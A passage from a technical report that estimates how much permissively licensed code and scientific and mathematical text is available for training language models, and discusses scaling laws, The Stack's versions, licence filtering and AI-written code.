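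Such studies often train most of their models at similar ratios of tokens to parameters, which makes it hard to separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training text. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests 24 published designs for this problem, and 13 fail. Luo's team used ratios from about one token per parameter to more than 600, so the problem should be less serious for their results.

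The study was also limited to one collection of code, and its largest test model was small by current standards. The team says it wanted to find the right form of the law, and that the law's constants depend on the experimental set-up. It measured only loss, not whether the models could write working programs. The best ratio of tokens to parameters for a particular skill can differ from the best one for average loss. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill "data-hungry" if its optimum has more tokens and fewer parameters than the general one, and "capacity-hungry" in the opposite case. A ratio chosen to minimize loss on company code may therefore not be the best for solving hard algorithmic problems.

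### Evidence that points the other way

Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He proposed that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on how far gzip, a standard compression program, can shrink the text. The harder the text is to compress, the more tokens per parameter it should need. Code compresses much better than prose, so he expected code models to do best with more parameters and less text than the Chinchilla law suggests. He estimated that this could have saved 24% of the compute for StarCoder, an earlier code model.

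Pandey fitted his law to artificial data rather than code. He wrote six grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings of symbols, and varied their complexity. For each grammar he trained models with 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters on up to 100 million tokens. As compute increased, the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell for the simplest grammar, where β was larger than α, and rose for the most complex one, where α was larger.

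Pandey's experiments provide little evidence about ratios as high as 150 tokens per parameter. Even his smallest model, with the most text, was trained on only about 24 tokens per parameter, and most of the others on far fewer. Some of the fits are also implausible, since four of the five laws he lists have a negative E, in one case −1,693, although loss can never be negative. He acknowledges that he had not yet shown that the result holds for real text.

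Both findings could be correct, because they involve different kinds of repetition. Pandey compressed each sample separately, so he measured repetition within a sample, while Luo's explanation is about repetition between files, since thousands of projects contain much the same code. A simple artificial grammar also has only a few rules, and once a model has learned them, it gains nothing from more text. Real code has simple syntax too, which a model would learn quickly, but it also has many rare libraries, algorithms and special cases, which would take a great deal of text to learn. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require fitting scaling laws to real code with different degrees of repetition.

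Pandey's conclusion has some support from real code, however. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study with code from GitHub and found that model size should grow slightly faster than the number of tokens, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls slowly as compute increases. They considered the difference from prose small.

*Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) fits scaling laws to StarCoder's training code and to filtered web text. At 10²¹ FLOP, the Chinchilla form of these laws gives about 30 tokens per parameter for code and 15 for web text. Both numbers are rough because the published constants are rounded. Luo's team also found that code needs more text, but their estimate of how much more is different. The ratio for code rises with compute in the Chinchilla form, but not in the authors' preferred version of the formula, which was fitted to the same runs.

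Luo's study deserves more weight than Pandey's because it used real code and checked its predictions with larger models. The studies of real code suggest that the ratio is likely above 20, but it could be anywhere from about 30 to 200 at the budgets tested. The table's column for 150 is best read as a cautious estimate, near the upper end of what the experiments support.

### Differences between programming languages

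The right ratio of tokens to parameters may also depend on the programming language. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code: Every Programming Language Matters*, trained 420 models, each on one of seven languages. The models came in ten sizes, up to 3.1 billion parameters, and were trained on up to 64 billion tokens. Strict languages were the most predictable. The irreducible loss, E, was lowest for C#, at 0.288, and highest for Python, at 0.566, presumably because Python lets programmers write the same thing in many ways.

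In the paper's chart, Python's exponent for model size is 0.221, the lowest of the seven languages, and its exponent for text, 1.217, is lower than those of JavaScript, TypeScript, C# and Rust. Yet the paper states that Python has the largest exponents for both and therefore benefits most from a larger model and more data. Because of this contradiction, these laws need checking before anyone uses them to decide how much Python to collect.

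In all seven programming languages, the exponent for text is larger than the exponent for model size so, by the derivation above, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as compute grows. Luo and colleagues found that it rises. One possible reason for the difference is that Yang's team used a parallel corpus, with matching programs in different languages, which may be more uniform than ordinary code from GitHub.

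Code in one programming language can partly replace code in another. The team trained some models on 64 billion tokens of one language twice, and others on those tokens once plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. For six of the seven languages, adding any of the others worked better than repetition. Adding C# reduced the loss on Java by about 20%. Python was the exception, as five of the six other languages made its loss slightly worse. A developer with too little Rust or Go code can therefore fill part of the gap with code in other languages.

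### Mathematics and scientific papers

None of these studies fits a law to mathematics or scientific papers, so estimates for them have to rely on analogy. The nearest measurement is in *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), which examines models trained on molecules written as strings of characters. For every notation tested, the best number of tokens per parameter fell steadily as compute increased. But the budgets were between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, at least a million times smaller than the smallest in the table of demand, and a list of molecules has little in common with a chemistry paper.

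The ratio can also be estimated in bytes. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* tested more than 1,300 models and found that the best number of bytes per parameter stays nearly constant when the tokenizer changes, while the best number of tokens does not. If 60 bytes per parameter also held for mathematics papers, which average about 3.6 bytes per token, training on them would require about 17 tokens per parameter. This assumes that a byte of mathematics is as useful for training as a byte of ordinary English. Papers are largely prose, so around 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable assumption. Formal proofs are more like code, with fixed syntax and many standard steps, and may need a higher ratio.

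### Training past the optimum, and sparse models

Most models that people use were trained on far more text than these laws recommend. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists about 143 tokens per parameter for Meta's first LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, 286 for its successor and about 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3. As with JetBrains' Mellum, the reason is the cost of running the model after training (inference), which the Chinchilla law leaves out. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls small models trained this way "inference-optimal".

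Under Besiroglu's constants, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 2.5 times as many tokens and 26% more training compute. It then needs only half as much compute for every token it reads or writes. For a model of Chinchilla's size, this saving offsets the additional training compute after about 2 trillion tokens of use. A model a quarter of the optimal size needs about 18 times as many training tokens. Developers with plenty of text can supply them, but a team that wants a small, cheap model trained only on mathematics or code may run out of text at a much lower training budget than the table suggests.

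Sparse models complicate the calculation further. In a mixture-of-experts model, the most common kind, each token passes through only a few of many groups of parameters. Training compute then depends on the number of active parameters, the ones used for a given token, not the total. JetBrains' second Mellum model has 12 billion parameters but uses 2.5 billion for each token. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 50 billion training tokens if only active parameters count and 240 billion if all of them do.

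Hoffmann and colleagues noted in 2022 that sparse models provide a large effective size for relatively little compute, although the advantage seemed to shrink for very large models. They also noted that the main study of how sparse models scale had kept the number of training tokens fixed, so it could not show how much text these models need. For a sparse model, 20 tokens per active parameter is therefore only a starting point. The formula D = √(kC/6) still applies if N counts only the active parameters, but k has to come from experiments with sparse models.

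## How much permissively licensed code exists

Probably only around half a trillion of the 4.9 trillion training tokens in The Stack v3 come from files with a permissive licence, because Hugging Face also kept files with no detected licence, which are very common on GitHub. Both figures depend on choices by the builders that changed with each version.

### Three versions of The Stack

BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released the first version of The Stack in 2022. According to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*, the team collected 220.9 million repository names from GH Archive, a record of public activity on GitHub, and downloaded 137.4 million of the repositories. These held 51.8 billion files, but only 5.3 billion were unique, so about nine in ten were exact copies. The stored files took up 92.4 terabytes.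 Selecting by file type cut this to 28 terabytes, and keeping only permissively licensed files left about 3 terabytes, the figure given in the team's paper, *The Stack* (2022). Later releases of the first version covered more languages and reached 6.4 terabytes.

In 2024, BigCode built the second version from the September 2023 archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit that preserves source code. The full collection was ten times as large as the first. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that the main difference is that the second version includes unlicensed files.

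They also give a total of more than 900 billion unique tokens, but Hugging Face lists about 550 billion for the same version. The larger number includes discussions of bugs, reviews of proposed changes, documentation and other text that BigCode added to train its StarCoder2 models. The smaller number covers source code, so it is the right one to compare with v3.

Hugging Face built the third version by crawling GitHub directly. It finished the crawl in August 2025 and released the dataset in July 2026.

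| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the code | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
| Full collection | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| After near-deduplication | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Training tokens | about 200 billion | about 550 billion | about 4.9 trillion |
| Files without a licence | left out | included | included |

### From 113.7 terabytes to 15.9

The figure of 113.7 terabytes was measured after licence detection. According to Hugging Face's dataset card, the pipeline picks out files whose names suggest legal text, such as LICENSE, COPYING or README, and runs the program ScanCode on them to identify any licence. It then applies the result to every file in the same folder and its subfolders, so a licence at the top of a repository covers the whole project.

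A file counts as permissive if the tools found at least one permissive licence for it and no conflicting one. Hugging Face removed files with a non-permissive licence from both the full release and the training release. Non-permissive licences include *copyleft* licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it under the same terms.

Removing near-duplicate files then reduced the collection to 99.3 terabytes. From each cluster of similar files, Hugging Face kept the one whose repository had the most stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. It broke ties by how many times other users had copied the repository, then by permissive licence, then by age.

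The quality filters and size limits removed 84% of what remained. Besides filtering for long lines and encoded data, the pipeline drops files with more than 100,000 lines, long files in data formats such as JSON, and web pages that are less than a fifth visible text. It strips the outputs and images from notebooks, which mix code with its results. It also limits XML, HTML, JSON and JavaScript to a fixed number of bytes each, and takes only a sample of any repository larger than 1.5 gigabytes.

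The second version went through nearly the same filters, and Lozhkov and colleagues list its size by language before and after them.

| Language | After near-deduplication | Training set | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 2,420 GB | 99 GB | 4% |
| JavaScript | 1,115 GB | 200 GB | 18% |
| Java | 548 GB | 200 GB | 36% |
| C++ | 354 GB | 211 GB | 60% |
| Markdown | 281 GB | 244 GB | 87% |
| Python | 233 GB | 192 GB | 82% |

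The 32 popular languages on the list made up only 6.5 of the 32.1 terabytes before filtering, but 1.9 of the 2.0 terabytes afterwards. So the filters mostly removed web pages and files in less common formats, many of which were presumably data. They removed less than a fifth of the Python, so looser filters would have kept little more of it.

Markdown, the format programmers use for documentation and project descriptions, was the largest item in the v2 training set, at about an eighth of the total. It is mostly prose, much of it addressed to users, so a developer who wants a corpus without general human text would have to filter it heavily or leave it out.

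### Why v3 has nine times as many tokens as v2

The sizes at each stage make it possible to split the ninefold growth into four factors, which multiply to about 8.9.

| Source of growth | v2 | v3 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the full collection | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB | 1.7 |
| Share left after near-deduplication | 48% | 87% | 1.8 |
| Share of that left after filters and limits | 6% | 16% | 2.6 |
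| Tokens per terabyte | 275 billion | 308 billion | 1.1 |

Only the first factor can reflect newly written code, and part of that factor may come from the change of source. If the other three factors had stayed the same, v3 would contain about 930 billion tokens.

The second factor includes the bug that *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports in v2's deduplication. The article does not explain the bug, but a change in v3 suggests how deduplication can discard too much. To avoid comparing every pair among billions of files, the software reduces each file to a short numerical signature and looks for signatures that partly match. A single false match can merge two large clusters of unrelated files, and the pipeline then keeps only one file from the merged cluster. In v3, Hugging Face added a check of the estimated similarity to remove false matches.

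Chopra ran the hashing step from the program that produced The Stack v2 on 31 large repositories, and it removed only 15.6% of the bytes, whereas near-deduplication removed 52% of v2. The gap is consistent with errors that build up at scale, but it is weak evidence, because 31 separate projects have a much smaller share of duplicated code than GitHub as a whole. Even if the bug accounts for the entire change in deduplication, it explains a factor of about 1.8, unless the files it wrongly discarded were more likely than average to pass the later filters.

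The filters and limits are the largest factor, although Hugging Face says the filters are the same except for small changes to the lists of languages. Java and JavaScript were both almost exactly 200 gigabytes in v2, which suggests that BigCode capped them. The limits in v3 cover JavaScript but not Java, and Hugging Face does not give their size. A chart in *Fresh Data for Coding Models* shows especially strong growth in C++ and HTML. Looser limits are therefore a likely cause, and some of the additional tokens are web pages.

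The extra text does not seem to have made the collection worse. *UltraData-Code* reports an experiment that took copies of a model with about 1.3 billion parameters after general pretraining and trained each on 10 billion more tokens from a different dataset. The copy trained on v2 solved 17.8% of a set of Python problems, and the one trained on v3 solved 25.4%. On problems in several other languages, the scores were 11.0% for v2 and 17.3% for v3.

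The same team also crawled GitHub independently, which provides a check on the overall count. The crawl covered about 192 million repositories up to 2025 and yielded 3.98 billion files after cleaning and near-deduplication. The team selected 12% of the files in 11 programming languages for their algorithmic content, and these held about 400 billion tokens. If the selected files are of average length, all the files in those languages hold about 3.3 trillion tokens. This estimate is somewhat high because the team kept half of each group of similar files instead of one. Still, the two crawls suggest that filtered public code on GitHub amounts to a few trillion tokens. *UltraData-Code* lists no screening rules that concern licences.

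### How much of it is permissive

A file without a license does not count as permissively licensed, because its author keeps the usual rights under copyright. GitHub's terms do let other users view the code and copy it within the site. Whether training a model on it infringes the author's rights is a separate legal question.

Hugging Face publishes statistics by licence alongside the full corpus, and these would settle the exact share. Several other measurements allow a rough estimate.

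The most direct evidence comes from the first version of The Stack, whose licence filter reduced 28 terabytes of code to about 3, so roughly 11% was permissively licensed. If a similar share of The Stack v3 is permissively licensed, it contains about 540 billion tokens of such code.

The consultancy EPAM studied GitLab, a smaller competitor of GitHub, and found that 77.7% of the public repositories created in the period it examined had no licence file. Of the rest, 37% used the MIT licence and 10% used Apache 2.0. Together they cover about 10.5% of all the repositories, which is close to the result for the first version of The Stack. The permissively licensed share of code may be higher, because EPAM counted repositories and licensed projects may be larger than average. EPAM also suspected that GitLab has more individual users and fewer companies than GitHub.

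A third estimate starts from the first version's training set, which contained only permissively licensed code and had about 200 billion tokens from 137 million repositories. At the same rate, the 224 million repositories in v3 would yield about 330 billion tokens, and v3's looser filtering would raise that number.

Two stricter collections give similar or lower totals. Common Corpus, a dataset of about 2 trillion public-domain or openly licensed tokens, includes 283 billion tokens of code. The openly licensed repositories that the Common Pile selected from The Stack v2 total about 4.8 terabytes, which is 7% of v2's full size, or 15% of its size after near-deduplication. The same shares of v3 would be 350 to 730 billion tokens. Filtering for educational value then reduced the Common Pile's selection to about 260 gigabytes, or roughly 80 billion tokens.

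These estimates suggest a strict count of about half a trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1 trillion. The true share could be higher than in 2022 because v3 favours files from popular repositories, and popular projects are probably more likely to have a licence. *Open source licensing 2026*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, also finds that MIT and Apache have greatly increased their share of usage over the past two decades, but this doesn't change the status of the many projects that have no licence.

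A developer who insists on permissive licences therefore has about a tenth of the text, which supports only a hundredth of the compute-optimal budget.

A team that wants the strict version should also start from the full corpus instead of the training set. When several repositories contain nearly the same file, Hugging Face keeps the copy from the repository with the most stars, even if that copy has no licence and another is under MIT. Selecting only permissive files from the training set would lose that text. The full corpus labels each file with its licence and its cluster of near-duplicates, so a team can filter by licence before removing duplicates.

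### Errors in the licence labels

Some errors come from the list of approved licences. The developers wrongly classed the MPL, LGPL and EPL as permissive in the first version and learned of the mistake after finishing their experiments. These are weak copyleft licences, which let programmers combine the licensed code with other code but generally require changes to it to stay under the same terms. The developers removed the affected files and, for the next release, used a list of 193 permissive licences based on a classification by the Blue Oak Council, a group of lawyers and programmers.

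Software can also misread the licence text. GitHub's records gave no licence for 97% of the repositories in The Stack v2, so Lozhkov and colleagues had to rely on the program ScanCode for nearly all of them. *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (2023) compares ScanCode's results with a hand-labelled sample. Most of the licences that ScanCode missed, in 42 documents, were unusual ones with no entry in its catalogue. It missed MIT and the most common BSD licence only twice each. The researchers caution that they did not design the sample to measure ScanCode's accuracy, but the result suggests that it rarely misses the licences that matter most for this count.

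Copying between projects is harder to detect. A programmer can paste a GPL file into a project and put an MIT licence on the repository, and the pipeline will label the file permissive. In *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training Datasets* (2024), Jonathan Katzy and colleagues compared 514 million files from code datasets with a collection of strongly copyleft code and found 38 million exact copies, about 7%. Every dataset they examined contained such copies, even though the builders had selected repositories by licence.

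An exact match does not show which project had the code first, and some authors release the same file under two licences. Removing 7% of half a trillion tokens would make little difference to the total. These errors matter more to a developer who must defend the origin of every file than to one who wants to know whether there is enough text.

### The cost of leaving out copyleft code

Lozhkov and colleagues excluded copyleft code because they were unsure how its developers felt about its use in training, and because there was relatively little of it. EPAM's figures only partly support the second reason. Version 3 of the GPL accounted for 17% of the GitLab repositories with a licence, compared with 47% for MIT and Apache together. If the proportions are similar on GitHub, allowing copyleft code would add at least a third to the strict count, or perhaps 170 billion tokens. That is small compared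 with the 4.9 trillion tokens of v3, but useful to a team that also rejects unlicensed files.

Limiting a dataset to permissively licensed code may reduce its quality more than its volume. This would exclude the Linux kernel, the version-control program Git and the GCC compiler, which are all under the GPL and which skilled programmers have reviewed and maintained for decades. The share of code lost also varies by language, because programmers choose permissive licences far less often in some languages than in others.

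BigCode's early experiments give some idea of how much worse models perform when trained without copyleft or unlicensed code. An early version of *The Stack* describes models with 350 million parameters trained on different selections of Python code. Those trained on permissive code matched the earlier models Codex and CodeGen at turning written descriptions into programs, while those trained on code under any licence or none did much better. The experiment does not separate the effects of copyleft and unlicensed code, though unlicensed code probably made up most of the excluded code. The unrestricted collection was also much larger, so the advantage may have come simply from the amount of code.

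### Growth, and code written by AI

Between September 2023 and August 2025, the full collection grew from 67.5 to 113.7 terabytes, or about 31% a year. This is a rough estimate because the two versions came from different sources with different limits on file size. The rate is far above the 3% a year that Kim and colleagues cite for web text. But public code would take about two and a half years to double at this rate, while the compute growth they cite would double demand for tokens every year.

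Counts of programmers' activity would overstate the growth in text. Chopra found that only 8.7% of the bytes in a changed file are new in a typical active project, and 1.9% in a mature one. The rest was already in the repository. The top tenth of changes contribute about 80% of the new text.

The Stack v3 leaves out project histories, which might double the text from active projects even after near-duplicates are removed. ByteDance trained its Seed-Coder model on about 100 billion tokens of such data. The gain would be much smaller for most of GitHub. Chopra sampled only projects with at least 200 recorded changes, while nine of the ten repositories in the preview on Hugging Face's dataset card have 16 or fewer.

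AI writes a growing share of the new code. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes the amount in the 2025 crawl as substantial but gives no figure. Simone Daniotti and colleagues, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python on GitHub. They estimated that by the end of 2024 AI wrote about 30% of new Python functions from programmers in the United States and about 12% of those from programmers in China. Coding agents have become much more capable since then, so the share is probably higher now.

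A developer who wants to avoid AI-written code, because the models that wrote it were trained on general human text, can keep only files from before AI assistants became common. The Stack v3 records a date for each file, though GitHub's dates are not always accurate. At 31% growth a year, code that existed at the end of 2022 would make up about half of the August 2025 total. Keeping only that code would reduce the strict count to roughly 250 billion tokens, or somewhat less if many older files have changed since.

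## How much scientific and mathematical text exists

Researchers have collected roughly 570 billion tokens of English scientific and mathematical text, less than an eighth of the code in the training version of The Stack v3. Only about 100 billion tokens have a clear open licence. The whole literature, including papers behind paywalls, may contain 1 to 2 trillion tokens.

### Papers that anyone can download

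In *SciLaD*, Foppiano, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of open-access papers, which are free to read online. They started from a June 2023 list by Unpaywall, a database of links to free copies of papers. Of 37.5 million links, 31.7 million led to a file they could download. Most of the others were incomplete or led to pages that block automated access. Large publishers often block it even for open-access papers.

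The team added papers from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical research, and from arXiv, a site where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post their work. This gave 35.3 million documents in many languages. About 20 million were English articles, and filtering them and removing near-duplicates cut that number by around half. The final dataset has 68.7 billion tokens in 10,999,210 documents, an average of about 6,250 tokens each.

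That average is too low for mathematics, because the team left out formulas, equations and the contents of tables, which software often garbles when it extracts text from a PDF. Leaving them out removes little from a medical paper but can remove most of the argument from a mathematics paper.

Two other collections kept this material. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gathered openly licensed papers from PubMed Central, arXiv and peS2o, a general collection of open-access papers. The Darwin-Science corpus of Qin and colleagues includes 26.3 million papers, many from scanned pages. The table leaves out the versions that Qin's team expanded with a language model.

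| Source of papers | Papers | Unique tokens | Tokens per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciLaD | 11.0 million | 68.7 billion | 6,250 |
| Common Pile, peS2o | 6.1 million | 45.7 billion | 7,500 |
| Common Pile, PubMed Central | 3.8 million | 36.8 billion | 9,600 |
| Common Pile, arXiv | 0.3 million | 4.9 billion | 16,000 |
| Darwin-Science | 26.3 million | 215 billion | 8,200 |

Kandpal and colleagues count training tokens, including six repeats of peS2o and arXiv, so the table divides their figures by the number of repeats. They also appear to assume four bytes per token for every source, which makes the arXiv figure slightly low.

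A model that reads images of pages can recover the missing formulas, but it needs about 3.25 seconds per page, so Foppiano's team used a faster program called Grobid. Processing 500 million pages with the slower model would take one processor about 50 years, or 1,000 processors just under three weeks. That was too expensive for an academic project, but a large AI developer could easily afford it.

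### Free to read, but not always free to reuse

Open-access papers do not always have open licences. Foppiano and colleagues could not identify a licence for 54% of their documents and judged 32.4% reusable. That share of 35.3 million papers is about 11.4 million, or 71 billion tokens at the average length above.

The Common Pile gives a similar result from a separate count, with 10.3 million papers and about 87 billion tokens across its three sources. Kandpal and colleagues accepted only licences that permit any use, which rules out Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or modified versions. Their total may count some papers twice, because peS2o and PubMed Central convert the same article to text differently and the deduplication could have missed such pairs.

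Anyone can read the roughly 2.5 million papers on arXiv, but only about 13% have an open licence. At 16,000 tokens per paper, the whole site holds about 40 billion tokens, of which a developer who trains only on openly licensed text could use about 5 billion. arXiv puts all abstracts in the public domain, but they total only 0.6 billion tokens.

Openly licensed papers are also heavily biomedical. Medicine is a field of study for about 39% of the peS2o papers, and PubMed Central is entirely biomedical. Mathematics is a field for only 2%, or about 136,000 papers. Even if all the openly licensed arXiv papers were mathematics, the total would be about 6 billion tokens.

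*Common Corpus* also has a scientific collection, under nearly the same licences as the Common Pile. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) selected its documents using the licences listed in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of academic work. The collection is broader, with theses, book reviews and clinical trials as well as papers, and about 15% of it is not in English. Kandpal and colleagues avoided OpenAlex because its licence information is sometimes wrong, so a developer who must be able to defend the use of every document would do better to start from the Common Pile.

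### Papers behind paywalls

To estimate the size of the whole literature, one can multiply SciLaD's average length by the number of works in OpenAlex. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) counts 256,997,006 works in the June 2024 version of the catalogue, with dates from 1400 onwards:

257 million works × 6,250 tokens ≈ 1.6 trillion tokens.

This estimate is probably too high, because many of the works are not papers. *OpenAlex* (2025) notes that the catalogue recently added records from DataCite, which mainly registers datasets. But 6,250 tokens is a low average. With Darwin-Science's 8,200 tokens per paper, the same count would give 2.1 trillion tokens.

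OpenAlex also misses some papers, especially Chinese ones. *Beyond openness* (2025) examined 734 Chinese journals and found that OpenAlex had fewer than half the articles from 91% of them. Even if OpenAlex had none of the 6.5 million articles these journals have published, adding them all would raise the estimate by only about 40 billion tokens.

A much stricter count in the same study of OpenAlex's coverage found 43 million English articles, preprints and conference papers by authors in the ten most productive countries between 2000 and 2023. At 6,250 tokens each, these come to about 270 billion tokens. A substantial part of the literature is free to read. Unpaywall lists more than 50 million open-access articles in all languages, or over 310 billion tokens at the same length.

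A few publishers control much of the rest. According to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026), Elsevier has registered 17.1 million journal and conference articles since 1997, Springer Nature 8.0 million, Wiley 6.6 million and the engineering society IEEE 5.4 million. Together these come to 37 million articles, or about 230 billion tokens. Agreements with these four publishers could therefore more than triple the supply of papers for a developer that uses only openly licensed ones, although some of the articles are already open access.

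Some countries' copyright laws also allow text and data mining without the owner's permission. This helps only if the developer can get the files, and publishers' technical limits on bulk downloading make that difficult.

### How fast the literature grows

The number of papers in Web of Science, a selective index, grew by 5.5% a year from 2000 to 2021, according to *Growth of global science* (2026). It cites other studies that put annual growth at 8 to 9% since the 1980s.

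The latest growth figure falls between these rates. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026) found 2.55 million articles in OpenAlex for the first quarter of 2026, and its growth rates imply an increase of about 7% over the same quarter of 2025. Single-author papers account for about 85% of the increase, possibly because AI tools help individuals write more papers. If so, some of the new text raises the same problem as AI-written code.

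At that pace, researchers would publish about 10.2 million articles in 2026, adding 64 billion tokens. A stricter count gives far fewer. *Presenting a classifier to detect research contributions in OpenAlex* (2025) reports that Scopus, another selective index, classed as research 22.7 million of the journal items from 2014 to 2023 that it shares with OpenAlex, an average of about 2.3 million a year. With 5.5% annual growth, the figure for 2026 would be about 3.4 million papers, or 21 billion tokens.

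These yearly figures can also be used to check the total. If output had always grown by 7% a year, everything ever published would be about 15 times the latest year's output. With the higher count, the total would be roughly 156 million papers and 1 trillion tokens, which is more plausible than 1.6 trillion.

ArXiv adds less text but is more relevant to mathematics and physics. It received about 244,000 submissions in 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). At 16,000 tokens each, that is about 4 billion tokens a year.

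Openly licensed text seems to be growing faster than the literature as a whole, which grows 5.5 to 7% a year and so doubles every 10 to 13 years. Kandpal and colleagues estimate that about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, though their estimate also covers code and other sources.

### Books and textbooks

Darwin-Science is also the largest of these collections of academic books. It began with 321 billion tokens from books, mostly scanned. Qin's team then used a language model to repair scanning errors and delete tables of contents, reference lists and similar material, leaving 251 billion tokens in 2.98 million books. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, omits the word "billion" in one passage, but its table includes it. Multiplying the number of books by the average of 84,396 tokens per book also gives 251 billion.

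The cleaning suits a restricted corpus in one respect, because the model also deleted prefaces, acknowledgements, and authors' affiliations and contact details.

However, most of the book text is not science. The table shows the cleaned tokens by field. The figures for papers are estimates because the team's breakdown by field also includes the expanded versions.

| Field | Books (billion tokens) | Papers (billion tokens) |
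|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social sciences | 148 | 15 |
| Medicine | 28 | 84 |
| Engineering | 22 | 13 |
| Mathematics | 11 | 25 |
| Computer science | 11 | 16 |
| Biology | 8 | 19 |
| Chemistry | 7 | 14 |
| Physics | 5 | 19 |
| Other natural sciences | 11 | 10 |

Excluding the humanities and social sciences leaves about 103 billion tokens of books and 200 billion tokens of papers. A developer who wants to exclude text about people might also leave out medicine, since much of it describes patients. Leaving out medicine would reduce the combined total to about 190 billion tokens.

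The team names PubMed Central, arXiv and a large collection of academic papers as sources, but describes the rest only as publicly accessible repositories. It does not state the books' licences. It has released 82 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the cleaned text, so another developer would have to collect most of the originals again and resolve the rights to use them.

Darwin-Science does not separate textbooks from research monographs, so its 103 billion tokens are only a rough upper limit on the amount of science textbook text it contains. The Common Pile has direct counts for open textbooks. LibreTexts, a catalogue of more than 3,000 free textbooks, provides 0.9 billion tokens, and two smaller sites provide about 0.16 billion. The Common Pile also has 3 billion tokens from a directory of open-access academic books. All of these Common Pile counts include subjects outside science.

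Textbooks are unlikely to make up a large share of any corpus. Going by the LibreTexts figures, a textbook has up to 300,000 tokens, so even 50,000 different textbooks of that length would hold only 15 billion tokens. They are useful for training because they contain step-by-step explanations and exercises.

Old books could add a little more. After filtering, the Common Pile contains about 9 billion tokens of public-domain text from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a digital archive of natural history. Kandpal and colleagues used only a quarter of it to train their first model. They gave less weight to sources that had produced weaker models in earlier tests.

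### Mathematical web pages

The web contains more mathematical text than the papers and books in Darwin-Science, but much of it is less formal. The largest open collection, *MegaMath*, has 371.6 billion tokens, of which 279.0 billion come from web pages, 28.1 billion are code and 64.5 billion are synthetic. The code comes from The Stack v2, so it belongs in the code count. The web portion falls to about 264 billion tokens without the "Pro" version, which repeats some of the same pages. The daVinci-LLM paper lists the same text at 231 billion tokens, probably because it uses a different tokenizer.

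These pages are hard to find because mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that most dataset builders use. MegaMath searched 99 snapshots of the archive and kept the English pages. Standard extraction tools often delete formulas, so MegaMath converted them to LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use for typesetting. It then used a small, fast classifier to detect words and phrases typical of mathematics.

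They trained this classifier on a million pages from an earlier mathematical collection and a million random pages. It scored over 90% on similar pages but only 81.8% on unfamiliar sources such as textbooks and arXiv papers. Changes to its training and text handling raised the second score to 98.8%. After removing near-duplicates, they extracted the remaining pages again with a slower, more accurate tool and filtered them with a retrained classifier.

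For *Nemotron-CC-Math*, a project at the chip company NVIDIA, Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) took the web addresses from MegaMath and three other mathematical collections instead of building another classifier. They retrieved 230 million pages from Common Crawl. A text-based browser displayed each page with its formulas intact, and a language model removed menus and other clutter. They then scored the pages for mathematical reasoning and kept the better ones, which came to 133 billion tokens, including 52 billion of the highest quality.

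Nemotron-CC-Math is largely a cleaner selection from pages that other teams had already found, so adding its tokens to MegaMath's 264 billion would count many pages twice. However, the teams choose very different pages. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues compared four collections, each with millions of documents, and found only 97,788 documents that appeared in all four.

A larger collection is not necessarily more useful. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues took a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters and trained copies of it on 300 billion more tokens, with 30% of the tokens coming from a different mathematical collection for each copy. On a set of competition problems, the copy trained on Nemotron-CC-Math scored 44.2%, the one trained on MegaMath's web pages scored 31.6%, and the one trained on OpenWebMath, which has only 14.7 billion tokens, scored 34.2%. MegaMath did better than OpenWebMath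 on school-level word problems, so the result depends partly on the test. Still, much of the 264 billion tokens in MegaMath's web pages probably adds little.

The larger problem for a restricted corpus is that these pages contain many conversations between people. The most common site in Nemotron-CC-Math is a mathematics help forum, with 8.4% of the documents, followed by a homework-help site with 5.3%. Students explain what confuses them, and other users guess at the misunderstanding, encourage them or lose patience. The top 20 sites also include a forum for business-school applicants and GradeSaver, which is best known for study guides to literature. A developer could keep only encyclopaedias and lecture notes, but would lose much of the text.

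Few of the pages have a clear open licence. Those on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites do, and the three largest of these sites in Nemotron-CC-Math contribute about 5 billion tokens.

The amount of mathematics on closed sites, such as paid homework services, is unknown. Some developers also have private collections. MegaMath cites 120 billion tokens for DeepSeekMath and 1 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. The Qwen collection would be almost four times the size of MegaMath's web text, but it is not clear how much of it people wrote.

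### Low and high totals

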